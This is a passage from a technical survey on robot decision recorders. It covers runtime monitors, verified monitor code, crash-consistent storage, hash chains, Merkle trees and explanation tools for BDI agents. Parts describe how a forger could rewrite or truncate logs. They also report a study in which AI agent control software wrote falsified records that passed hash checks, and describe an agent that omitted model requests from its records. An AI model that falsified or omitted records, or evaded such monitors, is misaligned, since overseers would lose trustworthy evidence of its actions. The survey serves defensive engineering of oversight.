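| 120 | Entry 41, turn left | None | 41 satisfied |
| 1,000 | Command 42, stop | 42 (until 1,200) | None yet |
| 1,150 | Command 43, reverse | 42 (until 1,200), 43 (until 1,350) | None yet |
| 1,230 | Entry 43, reverse | None | 42 violated, 43 satisfied |
| 1,400 | Entry 42, stop | None | Too late to change the verdict on 42 |

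Command 42 missed its deadline at 1,200 milliseconds, but this monitor acts only when an event arrives, so it raised the alarm 30 milliseconds late. If the robot had lost power at 1,160 milliseconds, the monitor would never have raised the alarm. A regular clock signal and a separate battery for the monitor would solve both problems.

This rule tests completeness. A second rule can test soundness by requiring every entry to come after a command with the same number and content. If entry 41 had read "turn right", the monitor would have reported a violation of the second rule immediately, and of the first rule once the deadline had passed.

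Both rules depend on where the events come from. The command event should come from the motor controller, because a bug that kept a command out of the log might also keep it from the monitor. The entry event should come from the storage device after it finishes writing the entry. If the recorder sent the event any earlier, a power failure could destroy an entry that the monitor had already accepted.

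Without the deadline, the rule would be a liveness property, and the monitor could never report a violation. Many monitors can return true, false or unknown, and here they would return "unknown" forever. The deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but it still can't confirm that the rule holds while the robot keeps running, because the next command might lack an entry.

### Comparing the log with the robot's movements

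A log can match the robot's commands and still misrepresent its movements, for example if a motor jams. A monitor can catch this by comparing each logged command with the measured position of the part that should have moved. If the log contains a command to raise an arm to 30 degrees, the monitor might check that the joint's position sensor reads between 28 and 32 degrees within a second. A reading of 5 degrees would show a fault in the arm, the sensor or the log, although the monitor could not identify which.

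*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a similar rule on a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The rule required a report that the camera mast was open after every command to open it. The researchers made the mast fail, so no report came. When the control program sent its next command, to turn the wheels, the monitor raised an error. A log of commands alone would have suggested that the mast was open. The rule had no deadline, so the monitor would have missed the failure if no other event had followed.

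A monitor can check only the data it receives. Goodloe writes in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that getting the necessary data is often a significant obstacle, which sometimes stops a project. Closed hardware and trade secrets can make a value impossible to observe, and engineers may then have to add a sensor or change the property the monitor checks.

The monitor should also keep working when the robot's software fails. Goodloe's group has investigated running monitors on the same computer as the software they check, but in a separate partition with its own memory and guaranteed processor time. A separate partition doesn't help if the monitor and the software rely on the same bad data. For example, if a motor controller returned the commanded angle instead of measuring the real one, the commanded and reported angles would always match, even if the motor hadn't moved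 correctly.

### NASA's Copilot

A faulty monitor could raise false alarms or miss real gaps in the log, so engineers need evidence that the monitor is correct. Copilot, a language for writing monitors, is one of the most thoroughly checked systems. Its development began in 2008, and NASA uses it on experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers.

A Copilot program works on streams, which are sequences with one value per time step. It reads some streams from the monitored system and computes others from them. Whenever a chosen true-or-false stream is true, the monitor calls a function, known as a trigger, that can raise an alarm or move the system to a safe state.

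Copilot monitors read values at intervals instead of receiving every event. This disturbs the system less, but a monitor can miss a change between two readings. An engineer could avoid this problem by giving the monitor two running totals, the number of commands sent and the number of entries stored. If the monitor reads both every 10 milliseconds, the trigger condition is:

stored(now) < commands(20 steps ago)

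In the example above, this monitor would raise the alarm at 1,200 milliseconds, without waiting for another event. If two commands arrived between readings, the total would rise by two, so the monitor would count both. But totals don't show which entry is missing, and one false extra entry could hide a missing one.

Copilot translates the program into C, a language that runs on most small computers. Streams are endless, but the C code uses a fixed amount of memory because it keeps only the values it still needs. It stores them in a ring buffer, an array in which each new value replaces the oldest.

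### Proving that the code matches the specification

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*, Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023) introduced CopilotVerifier, which checks the C code that Copilot generates. It uses translation validation, which means it produces a new proof for each monitor rather than proving once that the translation is right for every possible program. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) added two case studies from aviation.

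The main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C. At the start, all five stored values are 19.5. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the stream program and the C code should both turn the heating off. If the next reading is 5.9, the average falls to 20.5 and neither should do anything.

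The proof has to cover every possible sequence of readings. It does this with a bisimulation, a way of matching the states of two programs so that they stay matched after every step. Here, the states match if the ring buffer holds the same five values as the stream, in the same order. CopilotVerifier establishes three facts:

1. The two programs start in matching states.
2. If their states match and both take one step with the same new reading, their states still match.
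3. In each step, both programs call the same triggers with the same values.

The programs therefore agree after any number of steps. To check the second fact, the verifier uses symbols in place of actual temperatures, so a single check covers every temperature.

The verifier breaks these facts into logical goals and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a formula. If no values can make the two programs differ, the goal holds. The default solver is Z3, but users can choose CVC4, CVC5 or Yices instead. The thermostat needs five goals for the starting state and 44 for the step. Of those 44, ten compare stored values, thirty check that the code stays within its array, and four compare the triggers.

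The verifier exposed several bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. Some generated code read memory outside an array's bounds, and some would not compile. The C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, although the specification required 0. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory bugs.

The verifier took just under a year to build, whereas projects to verify whole compilers have tended to take several people several years. It has 1,854 lines of code, not counting the existing tools it relies on. One case study checks a monitor that detects when a drone gets too close to another aircraft, and the solver proved the one substantial goal in less than a second. In the other, NASA flew verified monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof covered the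 generated code, but the evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements.

### What the Copilot proof takes for granted

The trusted base is still substantial:

- **The compiler.** The verifier analyses code that the Clang compiler has translated with optimisation turned off. Engineers may use stronger optimisation for the version they install, and they have to trust that it doesn't change the program's behaviour.
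- **The models of both languages.** Existing software describes what the compiled C code means, and another library describes what the Copilot program means. An error in either could invalidate the proof.
- **The triggers.** The proof assumes that the functions the monitor calls do not corrupt its memory.
- **Stated assumptions.** Users sometimes have to declare facts that the verifier can't work out, such as a limit on an input. The verifier then assumes them.

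The solver's answers are another weak point, as is decimal arithmetic. By default, the verifier checks only that both programs apply the same decimal operations in the same order, not what those operations do. It therefore generated no proof goals about whether a division could fail in the aircraft monitor.

The proof also starts from the values the monitor receives, so it doesn't cover changes between readings. It doesn't show that the specification is right either. Goodloe recommends proving simple theorems about the specification as an extra check. His group did this for a rule that keeps two aircraft apart, proving among other things that it gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. For the log monitor, an engineer could prove that the alarm never sounds if the recorder stores every entry on time.

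### A monitor proved correct for every property

Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved VeriMon's monitoring algorithm correct in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, so engineers don't need a new proof for each property. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step, and then extracted a working program from the verified algorithm.

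VeriMon's logic can express time limits and phrases such as "for every serial number", so it suits the rule about commands and entries. A monitor for that rule can identify which entry is missing, unlike the Copilot version with two totals. But it must store every command that is still waiting for its entry, so its memory use depends on how many commands the robot sends within the time limit.

Schneider and colleagues also tested two unverified monitors against VeriMon. They gave all three the same inputs, compared the outputs and found bugs. An engineer could similarly run a faster, unverified monitor on the robot and use VeriMon to recheck its verdicts afterwards.

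The first version of VeriMon supported only part of the logic and was too slow to compete with unverified tools. According to *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, its successor, VeriMon+, added the missing parts of the logic, optimisations, and calculations such as sums and averages. The proof is still available in a February 2026 edition of *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2026). Users of VeriMon+ still have to trust Isabelle, the extraction of the program, the compiler and the software that feeds events to the monitor.

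Vélus is a compiler for Lustre, a stream language similar to Copilot. Its developers used the Coq proof assistant to prove that it translates programs correctly down to machine-level code. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that manual proofs like this one can cover features their automatic method cannot, such as decimal arithmetic. They chose the automatic method because they had an existing compiler to check and little time or money.

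### Detecting when a proof no longer applies

Model checking often relies on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, such as the assumption in Bremner and colleagues' proof that comparisons are consistent. Ferrando and colleagues write such assumptions once, in a notation called trace expressions, and generate both the model for the model checker and the monitor from them.

A trace expression describes which sequences of events are allowed. After each allowed event, the monitor replaces the expression with one that describes what may happen next. If the expression doesn't allow an event, the monitor reports a violation. In the rover example, after the command to open the mast, the only relevant event the new expression allows is the report that the mast is open.

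The researchers' other example is a car's cruise control. They checked that, once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. With no assumptions about the surroundings, the model checker explored 7,378 states in about twelve minutes. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions reduced the work to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes. For the rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

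Assumptions can also hide danger. The researchers changed the cruise control so that it never overrode the driver. The property then held only under the assumption that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. In a simulator, they broke this assumption and crashed the car. The monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver accelerated unsafely.

A recorder should store such reports with their times so that an investigator can see when the proof stopped applying. The reports do not show that the robot did anything wrong. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, point out that a violation might be harmless, and suggest responses such as handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

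The monitors were fast enough for many robots. On a laptop-class processor, they averaged about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 milliseconds for the rover. The time per event and the memory use did not grow with the length of the run.

### When events go missing

Robot middleware can lose messages, and a lost message can make a correct monitor give a wrong verdict. If the recorder stores entry 41 on time but the event confirming this never reaches the monitor, the monitor will report a gap that doesn't exist. If the lost message is instead the event for command 42, the monitor won't detect that entry 42 is late. When the entry does arrive, the monitor will flag it under the soundness rule because it has no matching command. Serial numbers help here too, because a jump from command 41 to command 43 shows that the monitor missed a message.

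Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, propose a way to continue monitoring after such a gap. The monitor considers every event that could have filled the gap and gives each a probability. In their example, a Mars rover expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While it is acting autonomously, the probabilities are:

| Message | Probability | Rover's next state |
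|---|---|---|
| Ping | 0.90 | Acting autonomously |
| Maximum speed | 0.05 | Maximum speed |
| Stop | 0.03 | Stopped |
| Low speed | 0.02 | Low speed |

If one message is lost, it was most likely a ping. Suppose the next message is "keep", which tells the rover to stay in its current state. The protocol doesn't allow "keep" while the rover is acting autonomously, so if Earth followed the protocol, the lost message was one of the other three, whose probabilities add up to 0.10. The monitor doesn't scale this total up to 1, because the lost message might have been a ping, in which case "keep" violated the protocol.

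The method works only if the number of missing events is known, because each gap must stand for exactly one event. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. If each gap could be any of four messages, ten gaps in a row would give more than a million. Ancona and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several monitors, which could compare what they observed. They have built a proof of concept but leave experiments in real settings for future work.

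The probabilities are only as accurate as the model that produces them. A robot in an accident may well be doing something unusual, so the most common explanation for a gap could be wrong. If the recorder filled the gap with the most likely event, it could add an event that never happened and make the log unsound. The recorder should mark the gap and keep any guesses separate, so that an investigator can tell them from observations.

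## Storing records so that loss and alteration show

A monitor can confirm that the recorder stored an entry, but an investigator may not read it until weeks later. The power could fail while the recorder is writing the entry, bits in the memory could decay, or somebody could change the entry on purpose. Defences against accidents do little against deliberate changes, so a recorder needs protection from both.

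### Power failure in mid-write

Storage hardware writes data in chunks, and engineers usually assume only that each chunk changes completely or not at all. A chunk is usually 512 or 4,096 bytes on a disk and 8 bytes on persistent memory, a fast memory that keeps its contents without power. The chunks can become permanent in any order until the program issues a "flush" command, which waits for all earlier writes to finish. A 104-byte log record fills 13 chunks of persistent memory, so a power failure could leave any of 8,192 (2¹³) mixtures of old and new data.

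*PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that no such mixture can corrupt a storage system. In its introductory example, a program replaces a piece of data and its checksum. Even if each is written whole, a power failure could leave any of four combinations, with either the old or new data beside either the old or new checksum.

| Data | Checksum | Result of checking the data |
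|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Valid, as if the update had never started |
| New | New | Valid, with the update complete |
| New | Old | False report of decay |
| Old | New | False report of decay |

A storage system is crash-consistent if it always restarts in a state its specification allows. For a log, this means the newest record is either complete or absent, and all earlier records are intact.

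Most verification tools check a function against a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. A power failure can interrupt the function between those points. Earlier projects extended the logic to cover this, but few tools support the extensions. LeBlanc and colleagues observed that a programmer can describe every possible result of a write before it begins. Their method, PoWER (Preconditions on Writes Enforcing Recoverability), adds a precondition to the write command that requires the programmer to prove that every state a power failure could leave behind is allowed.

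Let rec(s) be the log that the restart program recovers from the raw bytes s. If the recorder is adding record r to log L, every s that a power failure could leave must satisfy:

rec(s) = L or rec(s) = L + r

A recorder for persistent memory could meet this requirement in four steps:

1. Write the record into the free space after the end of the log. The restart program ignores everything beyond the log's stored length, so all 8,192 mixtures give L.
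2. Flush.
3. Write the new length, which fits in one chunk. A power failure leaves either the old length or the new one, so the restart program recovers L or L + r.
4. Flush again, and only then report that the record is safe.

If a programmer put step 3 first, the length would cover bytes the recorder had not yet written, so the precondition would fail and the verifier would reject the program. The proof of step 1 depends only on where the bytes go, not on what they contain. LeBlanc and colleagues provide lemmas for such cases.

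The recorder may still lose the record it was writing when the power failed. But an investigator can rule out the loss of any record that had passed step 4, unless the hardware failed to work as specified. The proof annotations do not slow the recorder, because the compiler removes them.

### Decayed bits

LeBlanc and colleagues model decay by marking some bits of the device as corrupt. Reading a corrupt bit can return either value, and the value can differ between reads. They assume that at most c bits on the device are corrupt, and that any two pieces of data that differ in 1 to c bits have different checksums. Under these assumptions, a matching checksum proves that the data are intact.

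Their checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard way to detect flipped bits. For the 64-bit version they use, c is 1 for data of any length and could be 3 for data shorter than about a gigabyte. A CRC will usually catch much heavier damage, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Decay and power failure can also combine. An earlier file system, NOVA-Fortis, keeps two copies of its data and uses whichever one matches its checksum. LeBlanc and colleagues found that this goes wrong if a power failure leaves new data beside an old checksum and the new data then decay into something that matches it. This would be extremely rare, but a proof has to cover it.

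Their solution is an 8-byte switch with only two valid values, CRC(0) and CRC(1). It fits in one chunk, so a power failure cannot leave it half changed, and any other value reveals decay. A recorder could keep two slots for its summary record and use the switch to mark the current one. To update the summary, it would write the new version and its checksum into the unused slot, flush, change the switch and flush again.

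### Verified storage and a robot's flash memory

LeBlanc and colleagues built two systems with these methods. CapybaraKV is a database that looks up each value by its key. It is written for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. CapybaraNS is a notary that numbers and signs hashes. It is written in Dafny, a language with its own verifier.

| | CapybaraKV | CapybaraNS |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of trusted code and specification | 5,244 | 414 |
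| Lines of proof and checked specification | 14,255 | 673 |
| Lines of verified running code | 5,531 | 278 |
| Time to verify on one thread | 54 seconds | 12 seconds |

A team spent about a year and a half on CapybaraKV. The later notary took about nine hours to write and verify once its specification existed. On one thread, CapybaraKV was about as fast as Viper, an unverified rival, and much faster than versions of Redis and RocksDB adapted for persistent memory. With 16 threads, it was faster than all three. But it took 53 seconds to start with a full 128-gigabyte memory, because it had to rebuild an index of its keys. During that time, a robot that relied on it would have to stay still or move without being recorded.

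A decision log doesn't need such an index. Microsoft's *verified-storage*, the code base that contains CapybaraKV, also includes a verified append-only log called pmemlog. According to Verus' *case studies*, pmemlog remains an append-only log across crashes and detects corruption in its metadata, such as the log's length. A recorder using it would need to add its own checksum for each record's contents. The code base also includes a version that stores several circular logs and can append to more than one in a single step.

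These systems target persistent memory, but a robot is more likely to have a flash card. PoWER doesn't depend on one type of storage, so an engineer could replace the 8-byte chunks in the model with larger blocks. If the card writes each block whole, a short record and its checksum can share a block, and the two false reports of decay cannot occur.

Flash also adds assumptions to the trusted base. A card's controller moves data around and might report a flush as finished too early. Frequent small writes also wear out flash, but a recorder that waited to fill a 4,096-byte block with 100-byte records would hold about 40 records in ordinary memory. At 0.6 records per second, a power failure could erase more than a minute of evidence. The recorder could instead rewrite a partly filled block for each record or carry a small backup battery, but the published speeds would not apply in either case.

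### A hash chain over eight records

A CRC, like the checksum in the draft EBB standard, does not stop a forger, who can recompute it. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, also turns data into a short value, 32 bytes long, but nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same value. This property is called collision resistance. A forger can still recompute a hash stored beside the record, so the hash becomes useful against forgery when somebody keeps a copy of it out of the forger's reach.

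A hash chain lets one such copy protect a whole log. Each chain value combines the record with the previous chain value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. To keep the numbers small, the example below replaces SHA-256 with a toy function that multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the record, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0. The records are a robot's distance readings in centimetres, and a forger changes the fifth from 15 to 35 to hide how close the robot came to someone.

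| Record | Original reading | Original chain value | Forged reading | Recomputed chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 75 | 871 | 75 | 871 |
| 3 | 60 | 142 | 60 | 142 |
| 4 | 45 | 459 | 45 | 459 |
| 5 | 15 | 286 | **35** | **306** |
| 6 | 15 | 905 | 15 | **528** |
| 7 | 40 | 179 | 40 | **456** |
| 8 | 80 | 644 | 80 | **258** |

If the forger changes only the reading, the stored value 286 no longer matches. If the forger also recomputes the last four values, the chain is valid again, and only someone who kept the original final value, 644, can detect the change.

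Even that would not be enough with the toy function, because the forger could also change record 6 to 392, which would bring its chain value back to 905 and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. A CRC has the same weakness. With SHA-256, the forger would have to find a collision.

The forger can cut off the end of the log without recomputing anything. If the forger deletes records 7 and 8, the remaining six form a valid chain that ends in 905. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar problem with signed logs. Without an independent checkpoint, a successful check cannot rule out that somebody rewrote the chain.

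A checkpoint for this log would be the number of records and the latest chain value, "8, 644", kept by somebody the forger does not control. It would expose the changed reading and the missing records. A checkpoint taken after record 6 would not expose the deletion of records 7 and 8, so a robot should send checkpoints often, but only after the flush in step 4. Otherwise a power failure could destroy a record that the checkpoint already counts, and the loss would look like tampering.

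CapybaraNS keeps a counter and the latest hash, updates the two together even if the power fails, and signs them with a private key. If someone other than the robot's operator ran it, its signatures could serve as checkpoints.

### Checking one record without the rest

To check record 5 against the final chain value, an investigator also needs every later record. This is slow for a long log, and it exposes private information unnecessarily if the log was recorded in someone's home. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The recorder hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one value, called the root, remains. The root can serve as a checkpoint.

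With eight records, a membership proof for record 5 contains three hashes: one for record 6, one for records 7 and 8 together, and one for records 1 to 4 together. The investigator hashes record 5, combines the result with these hashes in order, and compares the final value with the root.

*Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) explains that such a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes for n records. A proof therefore takes at most 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million records, and 17 hashes (544 bytes) for a day's records at one per second.

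A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose an insurer has the root for records 1 to 4 and later receives the root for records 1 to 8. The proof is a single hash covering records 5 to 8. If the insurer hashes the old root together with this hash and gets the new root, the first four records are unchanged. The insurer could demand such a proof before accepting each new checkpoint.

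### Keys that expire

Checkpoints need a network connection, and a robot may be offline for hours. A secret key offers some protection in the meantime. The recorder uses it to compute an authentication code for each record, and nobody can produce a valid code without the key. But someone who takes over the robot may find the key.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of AI programs, traces the remedy to Schneier and Kelsey, who made it impossible to alter earlier entries undetectably after a computer is compromised. In a simple version, the recorder replaces its key after every record with a hash of that key, and erases the old one:

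kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

A forger who gains access after record 8 is written finds only k₉. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the forger cannot recover k₅ and compute a code for a false fifth record. Such keys are called forward-secure. An investigator who has k₁ can compute all later keys and check every code.

The forger can still write false records from the ninth onwards. The forger could also delete records 7 and 8, leaving six valid records as if the recorder had lost power, so the log needs outside checkpoints. Anyone who has k₁ can forge the whole log, so the manufacturer should not be the only holder of that key. Erasing a key from flash memory also needs care, because the controller may leave an old copy behind.

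### Proofs about tamper-evident logs

The best-studied tamper-evident logs are the public ledgers of certificate transparency. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, give definitions that apply to logs of any kind of entry, and prove four properties of these ledgers:

1. A dishonest ledger operator cannot present two different lists of entries with the same root.
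2. The operator cannot prove that an entry belongs to a root if the list for that root lacks it.
3. The operator cannot link two roots by a valid consistency proof unless the first list is the beginning of the second.
4. A dishonest auditor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that the operator promised to add.

The proofs show that any successful cheat yields a hash collision. For example, if two different lists have the same root, comparing their trees from the top down must eventually reveal different inputs that produced the same hash, which is a collision. The fourth property also requires unforgeable signatures.

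Dowling and colleagues assume that auditors share all the roots they receive. If auditors didn't, a recorder could give the manufacturer one root and the investigator another, each with a valid history.

The fourth property concerns signed receipts, in which the operator promises to add an entry within a fixed time. A robot's recorder could issue one for every motor command. If the command were missing from a later checkpoint, the receipt would prove that the recorder was at fault. To preserve passivity, the motor controller would have to continue without waiting for the receipt. Dowling and colleagues point out that cryptography cannot force anyone to log an entry, even one they have promised to log.

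Their proofs are about algorithms, which a programmer could still implement incorrectly, so other researchers have verified Merkle-tree code by computer. *Merkle Trees*, a tutorial for F\*, a programming language with a built-in prover, includes a checked proof that any false membership proof yields a hash collision. *Verification of a Merkle Patricia Tree Library Using F\** (2021) proves a similar result for a library that uses a related kind of tree, assuming that its hash function, BLAKE2b, is secure.

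*Error Credits* (2024) treats the hash function as random and proves an upper limit on the probability that a checker accepts a false membership proof. For a fixed maximum number of hashes, this limit is proportional to the tree's height, so it only doubles when the number of records grows from a thousand to a million.

Checking the messages between the recorder, the checkpoint keeper and the investigator is a separate task. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* extends ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker, to handle ledgers built as append-only Merkle trees.

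All these results assume that storage works, whereas PoWER's corruption model assumes that nobody forges records. A recorder would need both kinds of proof, plus an argument that it sends checkpoints only after its records are safely stored.

### Chaining a store that overwrites itself

An EBB overwrites its oldest records when it runs out of space, which seems to break the chain. If the store in the example had room for four records, only records 5 to 8 would remain, but checking record 5 requires 459, the chain value of the overwritten record 4.

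The simplest solution is to store the previous chain value inside each record. An investigator can then start from 459 and work forward to the checkpoint value of 644. With a real hash function, a forger could not replace 459 with a different number and still reach 644.

Investigators also need to distinguish normal overwriting from deletion. If the checkpoint counts eight records and the store has room for four, records 5 to 8 should all be there. If record 5 is missing, something other than overwriting removed it. When records vary in length, the number that fit also varies, so each new record should include the sequence number of the oldest one still in the store.

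A forger could also overwrite evidence by flooding the store with new commands, and the chain would stay valid. Checkpoints would reveal the burst of records but could not restore the lost ones.

A recorder could instead group records into batches of 100, build a Merkle tree for each batch, and keep the roots after overwriting the records. At one record per second, the roots take less than 28 kilobytes a day. If a technician had copied some records before the robot overwrote them, an investigator could still check the copy against the roots.

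Keeping a record's hash after deleting the record can compromise privacy. Someone who suspects that the record contained a particular command could hash that guess and compare the result with the retained hash. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, provided the number is deleted along with the record.

### Tamper-evident recorders in use

Recent tamper-evident recorders mostly serve AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with Merkle trees. For each batch t, their recorder combines the Merkle root Mₜ with the previous batch's checkpoint:

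Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered event without false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which would be about 440 megabytes a day for a robot making ten decisions a second. The tests used artificial workloads and records from a coding agent, so a robot's small computer might be slower.

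Publishing a checkpoint for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $2 a day for a robot that writes one record per second. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. If they have, an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. For example, a manufacturer and an insurer could name one in their contract.

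Who keeps the checkpoints matters more than the technology. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run within the operator's systems may be tamper-evident, but others must still trust the operator. A manufacturer that ran both the recorder and the checkpoint server could rewrite both.

There is less work on robots. *AuthROS* (2022) uses the Ethereum blockchain to share and log data from robots that run ROS, the framework that preceded ROS 2. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) is probably closer to what a small robot needs. It describes shared blockchains as impractical for single small devices and uses Merkle trees designed for limited memory.

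### Intact records of things that never happened

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, true or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent. They made the agent's control software write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the language model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The same software computed a hash chain over its records, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

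False data can also enter before a record is stored. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2's security features protect messages in transit but cannot establish that the data match the robot's physical state. A chain would likewise preserve false readings from a dirty sensor.

Zhao proves that such protection can never establish by itself that a log is complete. A run in which the robot does only what its rules allow produces the same log, signatures and checkpoints as an otherwise identical run with one forbidden action that the recorder left out. Nobody who has only these records can tell which run took place.

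Comparing a log with a second record, from a source that the first recorder does not control, can reveal loss and alteration. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the language model and the control software, and checked the ledger and the software's own record against each other. In one set of tests, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's requests out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. On a robot, the motor controller could keep the second record by numbering and storing the commands it carries out.

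## Reports and explanations drawn from the log

Most people who want to know why a robot acted will not read its log but will rely on a report or explanation that a person or a program has drawn from it. That report can be inaccurate even when the record is accurate. Cruise's reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although the company had the dragging on video.

A report is truthful, for a given question, if every statement in it follows from the log and it leaves out nothing in the log that is relevant to the question. Write R for the report, L for the log, and Rel(L, q) for the information in L that is relevant to question q. Then a truthful report meets two conditions:

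- info(R) ≤ info(L)
- Rel(L, q) ≤ info(R)

These resemble soundness and completeness, but they compare the report with the log, so a truthful report repeats any errors in the log. Somebody also has to define what counts as relevant, and that definition serves as the specification. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues similarly say that when a software agent explains itself, its answer should include "all (and only)" the relevant factors.

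### True statements that mislead

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine, and its BDI agent chooses the route by two rules:

- **Rule A:** If there is a delivery for ward 4 and the corridor is clear, enter the corridor.
- **Rule B:** If there is a delivery for ward 4 and the corridor is blocked, wait three seconds, then enter the lobby.

In the lobby, the robot hits a visitor. Its log reads:

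| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Perceived: delivery for ward 4 |
| 2 | 10:00:02 | Perceived: corridor blocked |
| 3 | 10:00:03 | Selected: rule B |
| 4 | 10:00:05 | Perceived: corridor clear |
| 5 | 10:00:06 | Action: enter lobby |

The hospital reports that the robot perceived a blocked corridor at 10:00:02, selected the rule for a blocked corridor (rule B) a second later, and entered the lobby at 10:00:06. All of this is true, but the report omits that the robot perceived a clear corridor at 10:00:05. Rule B did not require it to check again. Without this information, most readers would wrongly conclude that the robot still believed the corridor was blocked when it entered the lobby.

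The report is truthful if someone asks which rule sent the robot into the lobby, because entry 4 is irrelevant to that question. It fails the second condition if they ask whether the robot had to use the lobby. For a vague question such as "Why was it there?", a broad definition of relevance is safer. It could cover every later change to a belief the selected rule depended on.

### The "why did you do that?" button

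A program can answer questions about an agent's actions by searching the log. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype for Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents. The prototype records changes in the agent's beliefs and intentions, the rules that applied, the rule the agent selected and the actions it took. Storing changes takes less time than storing the agent's full state at every step. The agent may switch between intentions, so each one has a number to prevent the search from linking an action to a rule selected for a different intention.

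The search works backwards. For "Why did you enter the lobby?", it would go through the hospital log like this:

1. Entry 5 is the action. The most recently selected rule that contains this action is rule B, in entry 3.
2. Rule B requires a delivery for ward 4 and a blocked corridor. The agent acquired these beliefs in entries 1 and 2.
3. Both beliefs came from perception, so the search ends there. If a rule had added one of them, the search would continue with that rule.

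To keep the answer short, the prototype stops by default once it has explained why the agent selected the rule. The user can click on a belief to see where it came from. Koeman and colleagues also omit the success of a rule's earlier steps, because they think few users would consider it part of an explanation. A dictionary then replaces program terms with ordinary phrases. The user might read, "I entered the lobby because I selected the rule for a blocked corridor, because I believed that there was a delivery for ward 4 and that the corridor was blocked."

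This answer gives a faithful reason, but it has the same gap as the hospital's report. The search goes straight from the action back to when the rule was selected, so it never reaches entry 4. An engineer could fix this by also searching for relevant changes between the rule's selection and the action.

The dictionary is part of the trusted base, because a wrong phrase would turn a correct search result into a false sentence. For example, "The corridor was blocked" would be an overstatement, since the log records only what the robot perceived.

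Koeman and colleagues did not prove anything about the answers and had not yet done a full evaluation. They showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides drones around oil rigs, and the developers thought their expert users would find the explanations useful. Explanations for people without such expertise are harder to produce. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose separate explanations for developers, designers and end users, but have not yet built the version for end users.

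AgentSpeaX uses formal rules to define the relevant factors, which include the agent's goals, the conditions that held, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences. Each factor has a time, so the program can distinguish repeated actions. In one example, a cleaning robot finds no garbage at time 1 and picks some up at time 2. The answer for time 2 includes the garbage the robot had just perceived and the goals that led it to pick the garbage up. If the log doesn't show the action in question at that time, the robot replies that it didn't do it.

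Winikoff and colleagues argue that missing information can make these answers less detailed but never wrong, under assumptions such as no action appearing in two rules. They don't prove this as a theorem, and they translated the cleaning robot's log by hand. A less detailed answer may also leave out something relevant.

### "Why not the other route?"

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the alternative as a filter. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six factors:

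- It wants kitchen coffee.
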